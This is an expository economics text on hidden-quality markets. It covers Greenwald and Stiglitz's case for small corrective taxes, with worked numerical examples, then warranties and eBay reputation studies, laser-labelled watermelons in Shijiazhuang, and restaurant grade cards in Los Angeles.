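In the basic example of Greenwald and Stiglitz, firms hire from a pool of workers of mixed ability, as they might at a union hall that serves many firms. An insurer can learn something from the deductible a customer chooses, and a bank can learn from a firm's offer to pay more interest, but these employers have no such clue. They know the average output of the pool but cannot tell one worker from another, so everyone earns the same wage. Greenwald and Stiglitz argued that a small tax or subsidy can almost always improve on such a market, even if the government knows no more about any worker than the firms do.

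### A subsidy worth more than it costs

Suppose 100 able workers each produce 2 in a day and 100 less able workers each produce 1. Competition makes firms pay the average, 1.50. Suppose also that when pay rises by 1 percent, able workers work 2 percent more, while the less able work only 0.5 percent more. Economists call these numbers, 2 and 0.5, elasticities of labor supply.

The government now adds 0.01 to the pay for each day's work. Both groups work more, but the able add more days, so average output per day rises and firms bid up the wage. A pay rise of 1 percent, or 0.015, would lead the able to work 102 days and the less able 100.5. Average output per day would rise by about 0.0037, a quarter of the pay rise. Pay therefore rises by the 0.01 subsidy plus a quarter of the total increase, or about 0.0133 in all.

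Over 200 days of work, the workers gain about 2.67, and the subsidy costs the government about 2.00. Firms break even, as they did before.

The extra 0.67 arises because the market underpays some people and overpays others. An able worker who works another day produces 2 and receives 1.50. The remaining 0.50 goes to everyone else through a slightly better average. A less able worker receives 0.50 more than he produces for each day he works. Hidden quality therefore works like a tax on able workers and a subsidy to the rest. The government's subsidy draws about 1.78 more days from the able and 0.44 from the less able. The difference is about 1.34 days, which at 0.50 a day is worth 0.67.

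No firm can achieve this alone. A firm that paid more would still hire from the common pool, and nearly all the benefit of a better pool would go to its rivals.

### Why price effects cancel

The proof covers any economy in which something without its own price affects people or firms. Greenwald and Stiglitz call this *z*. In the hiring example, *z* is the average output of the pool. Elsewhere it could be the level of pollution or the care that other drivers take. Each household and firm takes *z* as given, as it does prices, because its own effect on *z* is too small to notice.

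Initially there are no taxes, so buyers pay the price that sellers receive. The government then introduces a small tax *dt* on some good and gives each household a lump sum, possibly negative, that leaves it as well off as before. Let *R* be the money the government has left over. If *R* is positive, the government can hand it out and make people better off, so the original equilibrium was not constrained Pareto efficient.

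To find *R*, let *q* be the price buyers pay, *p* the price sellers receive, *x* the total that households buy and *y* the total that firms sell. The tax *t* is the gap between the two prices, so *dq* = *dp* + *dt*.

Households need an extra *x dq* to afford what they bought before. They could save a little by switching to other goods, but for a small price change that saving is negligible, because they had already chosen the best purchases they could afford (the *envelope theorem*). If the tax also changes *z*, households need a further *B dt*, where *B* is the extra spending, per unit of tax, that would make up for the change in *z*. *B* is negative if the change is good for them.

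Firms gain *y dp* from the change in price and Π *dt* from the change in *z*, where Π is the resulting change in total profits per unit of tax. Households own the firms, so these gains reduce the compensation they need. The government must therefore pay out

*x dq* + *B dt* − *y dp* − Π *dt*.

Replacing *dq* with *dp* + *dt* turns this into

*x dt* + (*x* − *y*) *dp* + (*B* − Π) *dt*.

Households buy everything that firms sell, so *x* = *y* and the middle term is zero. The government also collects *x dt* in tax, which pays for the first term. What it has left, per unit of tax, is

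*dR/dt* = Π − *B*.

The middle term contains the *pecuniary externalities*, the effects of one person's choice on others that work only through prices. When the price of bread rises by a cent, buyers lose a cent on each loaf and bakers gain it, so the total does not change. A price change can still cause a net gain or loss if it alters *z*, as a change in pay does when it affects who turns up to work.

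In the hiring example, *B* is zero because households do not buy labor. Average output rises by 0.0033, and firms hire 200 days of labor, so they gain 0.67. Competition for workers then passes this gain on as higher pay, a price effect that leaves the total unchanged. The result matches the earlier calculation. It also explains why any small tax or subsidy that raises average quality is beneficial. We do not subtract the burden of extra work on able workers, because they already weighed it against their pay when they decided how much to work.

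The remainder Π − *B* is zero if taxes do not affect *z*, if *z* affects nobody, or if its effects on firms and households exactly cancel. In the hiring example, it is zero only if both groups have the same elasticity. If the less able had the elasticity of 2 and the able 0.5, a subsidy of 0.01 would raise pay by only 0.008, and workers would gain 1.60 at a cost of 2.00. A tax of 0.01 would instead be an improvement, because it would raise 2.00 and cost workers 1.60. Economists call the inefficiency *generic* because it disappears only if the elasticities happen to be equal, and a small change in either one would bring it back.

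Such effects do not vanish in a large economy, even though each person has little influence on the average. One more able worker in a pool of 200 million raises average output by a tiny fraction of a cent, but that fraction applies to 200 million workers, so the total benefit to others is still 0.50.

The proof starts from an existing equilibrium and rests on these further assumptions:

| Assumption | What it does in the proof | Where it may fail |
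|---|---|---|
| Households and firms take prices as given and choose what is best for them | Makes the gains from switching purchases or output negligible | Monopolies; people who choose badly |
| Supply equals demand, and households own all the firms | Makes the gains and losses from price changes cancel | Unemployment; foreign owners |
| Everyone takes *z* as given | Leaves an effect that nobody has allowed for | A single employer that hires the whole pool |
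| Demand, supply and *z* respond smoothly to taxes | Lets us calculate the effect of a small tax | Markets that collapse suddenly |
| The government can compensate the losers | Turns a gain in total into a gain for everyone | A government that cannot tell who lost |

### Who pays

The subsidy costs about 2.02 once we count the extra days of work. The government can collect this by charging each of the 200 workers about 0.0101. Each gains about 0.0133 from higher pay, so everyone is about 0.003 better off. The government does not need to know which workers are able.

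This works because both groups start with the same amount of work. Suppose instead that the 100 days of less productive work come from 400 part-timers who each work a quarter of a day. An equal charge on all 500 workers would be 0.004 each, but a part-timer would gain only 0.0033, so the part-timers would lose overall even though the total gain is still 0.67.

The government could help them indirectly by using some of the gain to subsidize bus fares, if part-timers spend more on fares than the others do. Greenwald and Stiglitz give a general condition for this. Suppose the government knows what each class of consumers is like but not who belongs to which class, and can use only taxes on goods and a uniform lump-sum tax. It can then generally help some people without hurting others if there are more taxable goods than classes. It can use taxes on some goods to keep every class but one at its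 old level of satisfaction, and still have another tax to adjust.

The health-insurance market in which only the sickest fifth bought cover fails this condition, because it had only one policy to tax but a different class for every level of expected cost. That fits the earlier finding that this market is constrained Pareto efficient. The condition also requires the government to know how each class would respond to each tax, which is much more than the hiring example suggests.

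### Signals, extinguishers and alcohol

Greenwald and Stiglitz applied the same method to signaling. Rothschild and Stiglitz's separate insurance policies make low-risk customers as well off as possible, given that high-risk customers must not want the same policy and each policy must break even. Economists had inferred from such results that a government with no more information than firms could not help. Greenwald and Stiglitz replied that a tax can change the incentive to imitate the better type. For example, if bright students need fewer pencils to get through school, a tax on pencils makes schooling less attractive to other students relative to bright ones.

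A tax on schooling can benefit everyone in the earlier example, where 60 percent of workers are able. The lowest level of schooling that separates the types is 1, which costs the less able 1 and the able 0.50. Suppose the government taxes schooling at 0.10 per unit and divides the revenue equally among all workers. A level of about 0.91 is now enough to deter the less able, because schooling and tax together would cost them 1. Able workers pay about 0.545 for schooling and tax, and every worker receives about 0.055 from the revenue. The able keep 1.51 instead of 1.50, and the less able keep 1.05 instead of 1. If the able were fewer than half of all workers, they would lose, because their share of the revenue would not cover the increase of about 0.045 in their total cost.

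In the version that Greenwald and Stiglitz analyzed most fully, workers of varied ability fall into two pools, those with the signal and those without. Suppose the first pool produces 1.80 on average and the second 1.20. A worker who produces 1.50 and is just willing to get the signal spends 0.60 on it to earn 0.60 more, though his output stays the same. If a small tax dissuades him, he is no worse off, and nobody spends the 0.60. Both averages also rise when he moves, because he was below the first pool's average and is above the second's. The case for the tax is stronger if ability matters more in the jobs that people with the signal get, because the tax raises the average ability of workers in those jobs.

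With moral hazard, *z* is the average care that insured people take. Suppose a household is undecided about buying a fire extinguisher that would reduce its insurer's expected claims by 12 dollars. The household ignores that saving because its own purchase hardly affects the premium. A subsidy of a few cents could persuade it to buy, saving the insurer an expected 12 dollars. Greenwald and Stiglitz therefore recommend subsidizing goods that prevent losses, such as fire extinguishers, and taxing goods that cause them, such as alcohol. The gain from a small tax equals the fall in expected insurance payments, which the government can observe.

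A larger tax on alcohol also discourages drinking that harms nobody. The best tax is the one at which the loss to drinkers from a further increase, not counting the tax they pay, would equal the savings from fewer accidents.

If insurers could see everything their customers bought and set premiums accordingly, such taxes would add nothing. Arnott and Stiglitz (1990), in *The Welfare Economics of Moral Hazard*, found that competitive equilibrium with moral hazard is constrained inefficient except in certain limiting cases.

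### Contracts and rights that restore efficiency

In *Pareto Optima and Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection and Moral Hazard*, Prescott and Townsend (1984) proved that competition can be efficient despite hidden information. They treated contracts as goods that people buy at the outset, with no later trading. Each contract specifies what a person will consume in every event, sometimes by lottery. With these contracts, an equilibrium exists under moral hazard and is constrained efficient. An insurer that controls how much its customer drinks can account for the effect on accidents, so no unpriced *z* remains.

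Stiglitz considered such control unrealistic, as his cigarette example illustrates. Prescott and Townsend reported "fundamental problems for the operation of competitive markets" under adverse selection, although Stiglitz described them as having established efficiency in that case. A unit of insurance uses more resources when a high-risk person buys it than when a low-risk person does, and their ordinary system of prices could not handle the difference. The problem disappears if people can sign contracts before they know their own risk, but adults usually know too much about their risk already.

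Bisin and Gottardi (2006), in *Efficient Competitive Equilibria with Adverse Selection*, proposed a remedy for the insurance market that Rothschild and Stiglitz had studied. When low risks buy more cover, their policy becomes more tempting to high risks, who then need a better deal to keep them from switching. Low risks ignore this effect, so Bisin and Gottardi add a market in rights, similar to a market in pollution permits. A firm must buy rights from high risks before it can sell policies meant for low risks.

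In the earlier example with one high risk for every four low risks, both groups preferred a menu in which each low risk paid about 0.88 to support the high risk's policy. A market in rights could produce such a transfer, with competition setting the amount. Bisin and Gottardi proved that equilibria with these rights always exist and are efficient given the hidden information. Without the rights, their model still has an equilibrium, but it is not always efficient.

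Kilenthong and Townsend (2014), in *A Market Based Solution to Price Externalities*, extended this approach to a wide range of pecuniary externalities. In one of their examples, many borrowers sell their collateral at once, which lowers its price and makes other borrowers' loans harder to secure. They propose dividing the market into separate exchanges, each defined by the price at which people will trade there. Members may trade only within their own exchange, and they pay or receive a fee that depends on how their trades would push its price up or down.

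They present this as an alternative to intervention because the government does not have to work out the right tax. That is an advantage, but somebody still has to register the traders and stop them from dealing outside their exchange. Bisin and Gottardi acknowledge that their rights need a regulator to enforce them. The dispute in these cases is partly about whether an authority should set a tax or enforce a new kind of property. It is also hard to see what right anyone could sell in the hiring hall, since workers there make no choice that distinguishes the able from the less able.

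### Markets where people can trade freely

In 1986, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis reached a conclusion closer to Greenwald and Stiglitz's. They studied economies in which people cannot insure against every risk, for whatever reason. Kilenthong and Townsend explain that what people save and borrow today affects tomorrow's prices, and therefore who gains or loses in each event. A planner limited to the same assets can take this effect into account, but each trader takes prices as given, so the market outcome is inefficient in almost all such economies. Greenwald and Stiglitz list exceptions, including economies with only one good, which have no relative prices to change, and economies of identical people, who have no risks to trade with one another.

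Acemoglu and Simsek (2010), in *Moral Hazard and Efficiency in General Equilibrium with Anonymous Trading*, reexamined the question for employers who cannot see how hard people work. In their model, workers can buy at least some goods anonymously. Acemoglu and Simsek complained that Greenwald and Stiglitz's claim had become a "folk theorem", supported by calculations about small changes but not by a rigorous proof that such calculations are valid.

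Their own results depend on whether effort changes people's tastes among the goods that employers cannot track separately. Suppose an employer knows how much a worker spends on fruit but not which fruit he buys. If working harder does not change how he trades off apples against pears, his preferences are *weakly separable*. When workers have such preferences, the equilibrium is constrained efficient, and even a planner who could monitor every purchase could not improve on it. If effort does change these trade-offs and workers are not fully insured, that planner could always do better. Acemoglu and Simsek note that a planner who could monitor no more than the employers might not be able to.

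They also proved that small departures from weak separability leave the market close to efficient, so an inefficiency can be generic but too small to matter. In one of their examples, employers already keep workers away from the television by making them come to the office, so there is less reason to tax televisions to discourage idleness.

These results limit the claim about moral hazard more than the claim about blind hiring. In Acemoglu and Simsek's model, workers differ in how hard they choose to work, and a contract can reward the results. In the hiring hall, workers differ in ability before they arrive, and every firm draws from the same pool. *Information and Economic Efficiency* (Arnott, Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1993) traces the disagreement between the two groups of papers to their assumptions. That seems right, and the most important assumption is about how much of people's trading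 a firm or regulator can observe and control.

### How large a gain, and who would make it

The theorem guarantees an improvement, but it may be small. In the hiring example, each increase in the subsidy helps less than the one before, because rising pay narrows the gap between what able workers produce and what they earn, and makes less able workers more overpaid. If the elasticities stay the same and the lump-sum tax does not affect how much people work, the best subsidy is about 0.27 a day. The total gain is about 9, or 3 percent of the 300 the workers originally produced.

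Stiglitz concedes that nobody can be sure the inefficiencies are large, but adds that nobody can be sure they are small. He cites Peter Diamond's finding that a tiny search cost can lead to monopoly prices. Suppose every shop charges the same price and it costs a shopper ten cents to visit another one. Any shop can then charge five cents more without losing a customer. Every shop has the same incentive, so prices keep rising until they reach the level a monopolist would choose. A small imperfection can therefore have a large effect, but Acemoglu and Simsek found conditions under which it does not, so the size of the inefficiency has to be measured market by market.

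The government also has to know which way to act. Greenwald and Stiglitz suggest that it could test a sample of workers to see whether a policy raises average quality. In a large market with the example's mix of workers, the subsidy of 0.01 raises average output by only 0.0033. To distinguish that from chance, the government would have to test about 180,000 workers before the subsidy and as many again afterward. With a subsidy of 0.10 it would need to test only about 2,000 each time, but the risk of doing harm would be larger if it had guessed the elasticities wrongly.

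Whether to tax or subsidize a good can also depend on which problem we consider. Greenwald and Stiglitz would tax alcohol because it causes accidents. To explain the theorem in his lecture, Stiglitz imagines that drinking keeps less able workers at home, which improves the mix of people who turn up for work. In that case, subsidizing alcohol would be an improvement. Both effects could be present in the same economy. Greenwald and Stiglitz acknowledge that there are no simple prescriptions when there are several distortions at once, but they think one effect will sometimes be large enough to determine the right policy, as they expect with alcohol and accidents.

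Even a government that knew the right policy might not adopt it. In a footnote, Greenwald and Stiglitz say that they have ignored politics, and that critics may therefore claim they have not really shown that an improvement is possible. Stiglitz also left politics outside the scope of his lecture, but he argued that economists can no longer avoid it. When economists believed that no government could improve on the market, they had little reason to study how actual governments behave.

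Stiglitz's argument shifts the burden of proof to people who favor leaving such markets alone, since they can no longer claim that nothing better is possible. They can still argue that officials would choose the wrong tax or favor their friends. Stiglitz gives this some support elsewhere in the lecture, where he warns that when decisions are centralized, everyone suffers from the mistakes of an incompetent person in charge.

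## Online sellers and melon stalls: warranties and reputation

Sellers of good products can improve their market without government help. Akerlof listed several institutions that traders use to deal with hidden quality. A guarantee moves the risk of a bad product from the buyer to the seller, and a brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by buying from somebody else next time. He thought brand names explained why American restaurant chains most often open along highways between cities. Travelers know the chain but not the local restaurants, while residents can usually choose a place they like better.

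### A warranty as a signal

Suppose good and bad refrigerators look the same in the shop. A good one has a 5 percent chance of breaking down, a bad one has a 40 percent chance, and a repair costs 1,000. A warranty that covers the repair therefore costs the seller 50 on average if the refrigerator is good and 400 if it is bad. If buyers pay 300 more for a refrigerator with a warranty, the seller of a good one gains 250 by offering it and the seller of a bad one would lose 100, so only good refrigerators come with a warranty. Any premium between 50 and 400 has the same effect.

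A warranty, like schooling in Spence's model, works as a signal because it costs the worse type more. But schooling in that model uses up time and money without producing anything, while a warranty mostly changes who pays for a repair the owner would have needed anyway.

The warranty stops separating good refrigerators from bad ones if the premium rises above 400, because sellers of bad refrigerators would then offer warranties too. Buyers would pay up to 400 just to avoid a bad refrigerator's repair bills. If good refrigerators are also quieter, and buyers value that at 100, the premium could approach 500 when good ones are scarce.

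Buyers can also spoil the signal by misusing the product. If owners with a warranty take less care, and the chance of a breakdown rises by 30 percentage points for both types, the warranty costs the seller 350 for a good refrigerator and 700 for a bad one. A premium of 300 then covers neither. Sellers can refuse to pay for misuse, but then buyers have to worry that the seller will blame them for faults they didn't cause.

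The seller may also vanish before the claims arrive. If the seller of a bad refrigerator expects to honor only half the claims, the warranty costs her 200, and she profits from the premium of 300. In this example, the warranty stops signaling quality once such sellers expect to honor fewer than three quarters of their claims.

### A car listing as a contract

A seller can also make a binding promise about what the product is like now. Lewis (2009), in *Asymmetric Information, Adverse Selection and Online Disclosure*, studied eBay Motors, where people bought about 36,000 used cars a month, three quarters of them from sellers in another state. Few bidders could inspect a car before bidding. Lewis argued that the listing protected them because it worked as a contract to deliver the car shown. A false description is fraud, and eBay kept the page for at least 20 days after the sale. Most buyers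 collected the car in person, so they could often check it against the description before they paid.

Lewis analyzed 82,538 listings of 18 car models. After he allowed for age, mileage and other recorded features, listings with ten photos had prices about 1.75 percent higher than listings with nine, or about $190 for the average car. An extra photo showing rust would be unlikely to raise the price, so the difference probably arises largely because owners of good cars have more to show. Photos mattered more for older cars, which vary more in condition, and less for cars still under the manufacturer's warranty.

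To find out whether the photos themselves affected prices, Lewis looked at dealers who upgraded to listing software that made photos easier to post. The number of photos they posted rose much more than it did for dealers who did not upgrade, and he estimated that the extra photos raised prices. He found no sign that dealers upgraded just when they began to sell better cars, which could also have raised prices.

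The cost of proving quality can drive some cars out of the market. In one of Lewis's examples, a good car is worth $2,500 to buyers and $2,000 to its owner, a middling car $1,800 and $1,500, and a bad car $1,100 and $1,000. The three types are equally common, and proof of quality costs $400. The owner of the good car pays for proof and sells. The owner of the middling car would be left with $1,400 if she paid for proof. Without proof, she would get at most $1,450, the average value of a middling and a bad car to buyers. Both amounts are below the $1,500 the car is worth to her, so she keeps it, and only the good and bad cars sell.

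Sellers' feedback ratings on eBay had little effect on car prices. Lewis suggests that most people sell too few cars to build a record, and that the score mixes their car sales with everything else they have sold.

### When honesty pays

A contract protects a buyer only against faults she can prove. For anything else, she depends on the seller wanting to be trusted again. Economists model this as a repeated game, in which a seller meets new buyers in each period who know how he treated earlier ones.

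Suppose a seller earns 10 more in each period if buyers trust him. He could gain an extra 100 once by cheating, but nobody would trust him afterward. Let the discount factor *δ* be the value today of receiving one unit of money next period. The premium he would lose from next period onward is worth

10*δ* + 10*δ*² + 10*δ*³ + … = 10*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

He stays honest only if this is at least 100, which requires *δ* to be at least 10/11, or about 0.91. If a period is a year, that corresponds to an interest rate of at most 10 percent. The discount factor also has to reflect the chance that he will go out of business. If he has a one-in-ten chance of closing each period, a factor of 0.95 falls to 0.855, which is below the threshold, so he cheats.

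If *δ* is 0.95 and his business is secure, the future premium is worth 190 and honesty is more profitable. This assumes that buyers find out about cheating by the next period. If they take one period longer, he can cheat twice before they react, gaining 195 in today's money and losing a later premium worth only about 181. If buyers never learn the quality of what they bought, as with some AI services, they have no reason to stop trusting him.

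The seller must also be unable to escape his record. If he can open a new account under another name, he loses only the premium he goes without as a newcomer. With a discount factor of 0.95, this would deter him from cheating and starting again only if all newcomers, including honest ones, went without the premium for at least 15 periods.

Finally, buyers have to report what happened. A seller who cheats has an expected loss of 190 times the chance that the cheating becomes public, so the seller cheats if that chance is below about 53 percent.

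### One postcard dealer under eight names

Sellers with better ratings may also write better descriptions or have better goods, so comparing prices across sellers cannot isolate the value of a rating. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) avoided this problem by having one seller use several accounts. John Swanson, a dealer in old postcards and a co-author of the study, had an eBay account with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He created seven new accounts and prepared matched pairs of postcard lots. He then sold one lot from each pair under his established name and the other under a new one, with the assignment made at random.

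The established account sold 63 percent of its lots and the new accounts sold 56 percent. Taking unsold lots into account, Resnick and colleagues estimated that buyers would pay 8.1 percent more to the established seller. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to about 18 percent. Some of the premium may have come from repeat customers. When bidders are counted separately for each lot, people who had previously left feedback for the established account made up 24 percent of its bidders and 11 percent of the new accounts' bidders.

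On the median lot, which sold for $14.99, the premium is a little over $1.20. If the dealer kept the money and sent nothing, he would gain at most about as much as the premium on 13 later sales. He listed dozens of items a week, so even a small premium could keep him honest, if one complaint would cost him the premium and he didn't cheat many buyers at once.

A second experiment gives some reason to doubt that one complaint would do so. The researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative comments on each account, such as that the item was not as described. Swanson then listed 35 more matched pairs. The accounts with complaints sold 14 lots and those without sold 16, and Resnick and colleagues found no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. With so few pairs, they could have missed a moderate effect, and buyers may have distrusted brief complaints from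 people who had no feedback of their own.

Resnick and colleagues thought buyers most likely looked only at the overall score, which subtracted negative ratings from positive ones and so barely changed. They cite a later finding by Cabral and Hortaçsu that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it in 2003. Yet an early complaint helped predict later ones. Among eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings in 1999, 0.7 percent of sales led to a neutral or negative rating if the seller had never received one, compared with 2.5 percent if the seller had received exactly one.

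### Why nearly every rating is good

In the same early data, buyers gave sellers negative feedback only 1 percent of the time. Nosko and Tadelis used eBay's records to argue, in *The Limits of Reputation in Platform Markets*, that such reputations are biased. One reason is that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience than after a good one (Hui, Klein and Stahl, *Learning from Online Ratings*, 2024).

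Suppose 60 percent of satisfied buyers leave a rating but only 10 percent of dissatisfied ones do. A seller who disappoints one customer in ten receives 54 good ratings and one bad one for every 100 sales, so 98 percent of his ratings are good. A seller who disappoints one in five receives 48 good ratings and two bad ones, or 96 percent good. The second seller is twice as likely to disappoint, but shoppers see a difference of only two percentage points in the ratings.

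Fear of retaliation can also keep complaints out of the record. Until May 2008, an eBay seller could answer a negative rating by giving the buyer one in return. Hui, Saeedi and Sundaresan, in *Adverse Selection or Moral Hazard, An Empirical Study*, found that overall marketplace quality improved after eBay stopped this. Better information could improve a market by driving out bad sellers or by reducing moral hazard, which means making the same sellers behave better. Klein, Lambertz and Stahl (2016) concluded that more accurate reports on eBay mainly reduced moral hazard, because sellers did not leave the market at a higher rate.

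Bad sellers also harm good ones, because a buyer may judge the whole platform by a single purchase. A seller who sends a broken lamp may drive away a customer who would have bought from other sellers. He has no reason to consider the sales they lose, just as the owners of good cars in Akerlof's model ignore their effect on average quality. The platform bears much of that loss, and it has information beyond the ratings. Nosko and Tadelis built a measure of seller quality that users could not see, and showed in a controlled experiment that eBay could benefit from giving better sellers priority.

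A platform can also refund dissatisfied buyers and recover the money from sellers. If this cuts the gain from cheating in the earlier example from 100 to 40, a discount factor of 0.8 is enough to keep the seller honest. But buyers who expect a refund have less reason to pay extra for a trusted seller. If the premium falls from 10 to 4, the required discount factor returns to 10/11. The seller's reputation then gives him no more reason to be honest than it did without refunds, though buyers lose less when he cheats.

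### Watermelons in Shijiazhuang

In *Melons as Lemons*, Bai (2025) found that watermelon sellers in the street markets of Shijiazhuang, a large Chinese city, each offered a single pile at a single price, although sweetness varied greatly within the pile. Households said they would pay 28 percent more on average for a better pile, but 98 percent of them thought that no local seller was consistently better than the others. Yet these markets seem well suited to reputation, because many fruit sellers have kept the same stall for years, the typical household buys a watermelon every week in summer, and buyers know whether it is sweet as soon as they eat it.

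The sellers knew more about the melons' quality than their customers did. Bai asked 30 sellers and 150 shoppers to sort melons into a better and a worse pile, then measured the sugar content. The sellers' better piles were sweeter than the unsorted melons, while the shoppers' were not. A seller could therefore have sorted the melons and charged more for the good ones.

In the summer of 2014, Bai recruited 60 sellers in 60 markets, who agreed to sell their melons in a premium pile and an ordinary pile for at least two weeks. Every morning, assistants labeled the premium melons for two thirds of the sellers, either with a sticker that read "premium watermelon" or with the same words cut into the rind by laser. The other sellers got no labels. Sellers didn't pay for the labels, but shoppers weren't told this. A laser machine cost about $8,000. In an earlier survey, shoppers said they would pay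 23 percent more for laser-marked melons and 4.5 percent more for melons with stickers, though the sticker result was not statistically significant.

Sellers without labels soon went back to a single pile. Most sellers with labels kept two piles, but the quality of their premium melons differed. Those from sellers with laser labels were about half a degree sweeter on the sugar scale than those from sellers with stickers, a difference people could taste. Some sellers with stickers labeled everything except a few visibly bad melons.

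Bai estimated that laser labels raised sales profits by 30 to 40 percent compared with no label, while stickers made no significant difference. The evidence on profits is weaker than the evidence on sweetness, because the profit comparison involved only about ten sellers per group and its *p*-value ranged from 0.03 to 0.11 depending on the method.

Bai also paid half the sellers a weekly bonus if their premium melons passed two sweetness checks. The bonus improved quality among sellers using either type of label. When it ended after about five weeks, quality stayed up among sellers with laser labels but seemed to fall among those with stickers.

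Shoppers' initial beliefs help explain the difference. Bai estimated from household purchase diaries that shoppers gave a seller with laser labels a 24 percent chance of being skilled at sorting, but a seller with stickers only 4 percent. One satisfying melon raised these figures to about 40 and 9 percent. A seller with stickers would therefore have to sort carefully for a long time before customers paid for the effort.

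A label can raise these beliefs only if fraud doesn't pay. Suppose shoppers value a sweet melon at 1 and a bland one at 0, and that 80 percent of sorted melons are sweet but only 30 percent of unsorted ones. A fraud who labels unsorted melons can charge 0.80 instead of 0.30 until a customer gets a bland one. If he has one customer per period, a discount factor of 0.95 and no way to regain trust, the fraud is worth 0.50/(1 − 0.95 × 0.30), or about 0.70. In Bai's model, the label must cost at least that much to deter such sellers. A sticker costs almost nothing, and Chinese shoppers had seen many forged certification stickers. If buyers discovered fraud faster, a cheaper label would be enough.

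The experiment ended in September, and Bai's team took the laser machines away. A year later they traced 57 of the sellers, and none of them was still sorting melons by quality. Shoppers may have thought the laser mark was a supplier's brand. If so, their trust would have ended when the mark disappeared.

The sellers had little reason to buy a machine themselves. Bai calculates that recovering the cost would take close to 12 years. Even this seems too optimistic, because it would take roughly 12 years if a seller spent the entire profit from each watermelon season on the machine. Counting only the extra 30 to 40 percent in profit, it would take about 30 years or more. Renting out the machine cheaply would not solve the problem, since sellers of bland melons could rent it too. A larger company can spread the cost over many more melons, and the seed company that invented the laser label later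 sold laser-branded watermelons in several Chinese cities.

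## Restaurant grades and vehicle inspections: disclosure and certification

A restaurant with a health inspector's report can prove how clean its kitchen is by hanging the report in the window, whereas a melon seller in Shijiazhuang could not prove that a melon was sweet without cutting it open. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each argued that when quality is easy to prove, all sellers but the worst will prove it, even if no law requires them to. Economists call this the *full-disclosure result*.

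### How silence becomes bad news

Suppose inspectors give every restaurant a grade from 1 to 5, and each grade is equally common. Diners pay an amount equal to the grade they expect. A restaurant can show its grade or hide it, but cannot fake it.

If no restaurant shows its grade, diners expect the average, 3. Restaurants with a 5 or a 4 can earn more by showing theirs. Diners then realize that the remaining restaurants have a 1, 2 or 3, so they expect an average of 2 and pay accordingly. Restaurants with a 3 now show their grade too, which lowers the expected average to 1.5, so those with a 2 follow. Only restaurants with a 1 still hide their grade, and diners can infer what it is. Akerlof's car market unravels in the same way, except that owners of good cars withdraw them from sale instead of revealing their quality.

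Now suppose showing a grade costs 0.6, perhaps because the restaurant has to pay for the inspection. Restaurants with a 4 still gain by showing it, since they keep 3.4 instead of the 3 they would get by staying silent. Restaurants with a 3 then gain too, keeping 2.4 instead of 2. But a restaurant with a 2 would keep 1.4 by showing its grade and gets 1.5 by staying silent. The process stops there, so the 1s and 2s both stay silent and diners can't tell them apart.

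Another equilibrium is possible with the same numbers. If diners initially believed that every silent restaurant had a 1, restaurants with a 2 would pay to show their grade, because they would earn 1.4 instead of 1. Only the 1s would then stay silent, which would confirm the belief, and both the 1s and the 2s would earn less than if they had all stayed silent.

When restaurants graded 1 and 2 don't show their grades, the average restaurant keeps 2.64, compared with 3 if no restaurant could show a grade. As long as grades are fixed, disclosure in this example only moves money between restaurants and uses some of it up. The case for disclosure depends on how people respond to the information. A restaurant that cleans its kitchen and moves from a 3 to a 4 earns 1 more if diners can see the grade and nothing extra if they can't.

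The argument also assumes that diners are suspicious when a restaurant discloses nothing. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this assumption in a laboratory game in which a sender could reveal or withhold private information and a receiver had to act on what he learned. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Without repeated feedback, many receivers were not skeptical enough when senders withheld information. Senders predicted receivers' behavior accurately on average, and how much they withheld depended strongly on those predictions.

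In the restaurant example, suppose diners are willing to pay 2.2 at a restaurant that doesn't show its grade. Restaurants with a grade of 2 then hide it even if showing it is free, and diners overpay by 0.7 on average at the restaurants that hide their grades. Diners may not learn this from experience, because those who fall ill often cannot tell which meal made them sick.

Restaurants in Maricopa County, Arizona, disclosed much less than the theory predicts. The county introduced voluntary grade cards in 2011. In *Incomplete Disclosure*, Bederson, Jin and colleagues (2016) found that only 58 percent of the inspections that followed led to a grade online. The full-disclosure result would hold only if nearly all the others had earned the lowest grade, which is hard to believe. They attribute some of the nondisclosure to *countersignaling*, in which a restaurant that already has a good reputation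 shows its confidence by not posting a grade.

### Grade cards in Los Angeles

A government can make every restaurant show its grade instead of relying on suspicion. In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens, and two months later the county began issuing grade cards. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, a score in the 80s a B and a score in the 70s a C. Restaurants below 70 received a card showing their numerical score. Some cities in the county required restaurants to display the card at once, while others left display optional for several months.

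Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied inspections and sales from 1996 to 1998. The average hygiene score rose from about 75 to about 90, but the county had also changed its scoring rules twice. Jin and Leslie estimated that one change added about 8 points and the other about 2. They attributed a rise of 4.4 points to the grade cards where display was compulsory and 3.25 points where it was optional.

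The full-disclosure result would explain why compulsory and optional display had such similar effects. However, Jin and Leslie warned that restaurants in cities where display was optional may have been preparing for it to become compulsory, as it did in most of these cities within a year.

Diners responded to the cards. Before 1998, a restaurant's revenue did not change when its hygiene score did. Under compulsory display, revenue rose by 5.7 percent for restaurants with an A, or nearly $15,000 a year for an average restaurant. It rose by 0.7 percent for those with a B and fell by 1 percent for those with a C. Where display was optional, Jin and Leslie found no significant difference between restaurants with an A and those with a B or C. They noted that news coverage had emphasized the compulsory rule without explaining that many cities had not adopted it, so diners may not have known that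 a restaurant without a card could be hiding one.

The response also depends on where people see the information. *Digitizing Disclosure* found that putting San Francisco restaurants' hygiene scores on the review site Yelp reduced purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to others. A warning shown only on the pages of low-scoring restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9 percent, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive another.

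### Whether the food became safer

Once a low grade cost a restaurant money, inspectors may have become more lenient, which would raise scores without making any kitchen cleaner. To rule this out, Jin and Leslie looked at hospital admissions for foodborne illness. They estimated that the cards had reduced such admissions by about 20 percent, and concluded that hygiene had really improved. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted restaurant grades, and supporters often cited this estimate.

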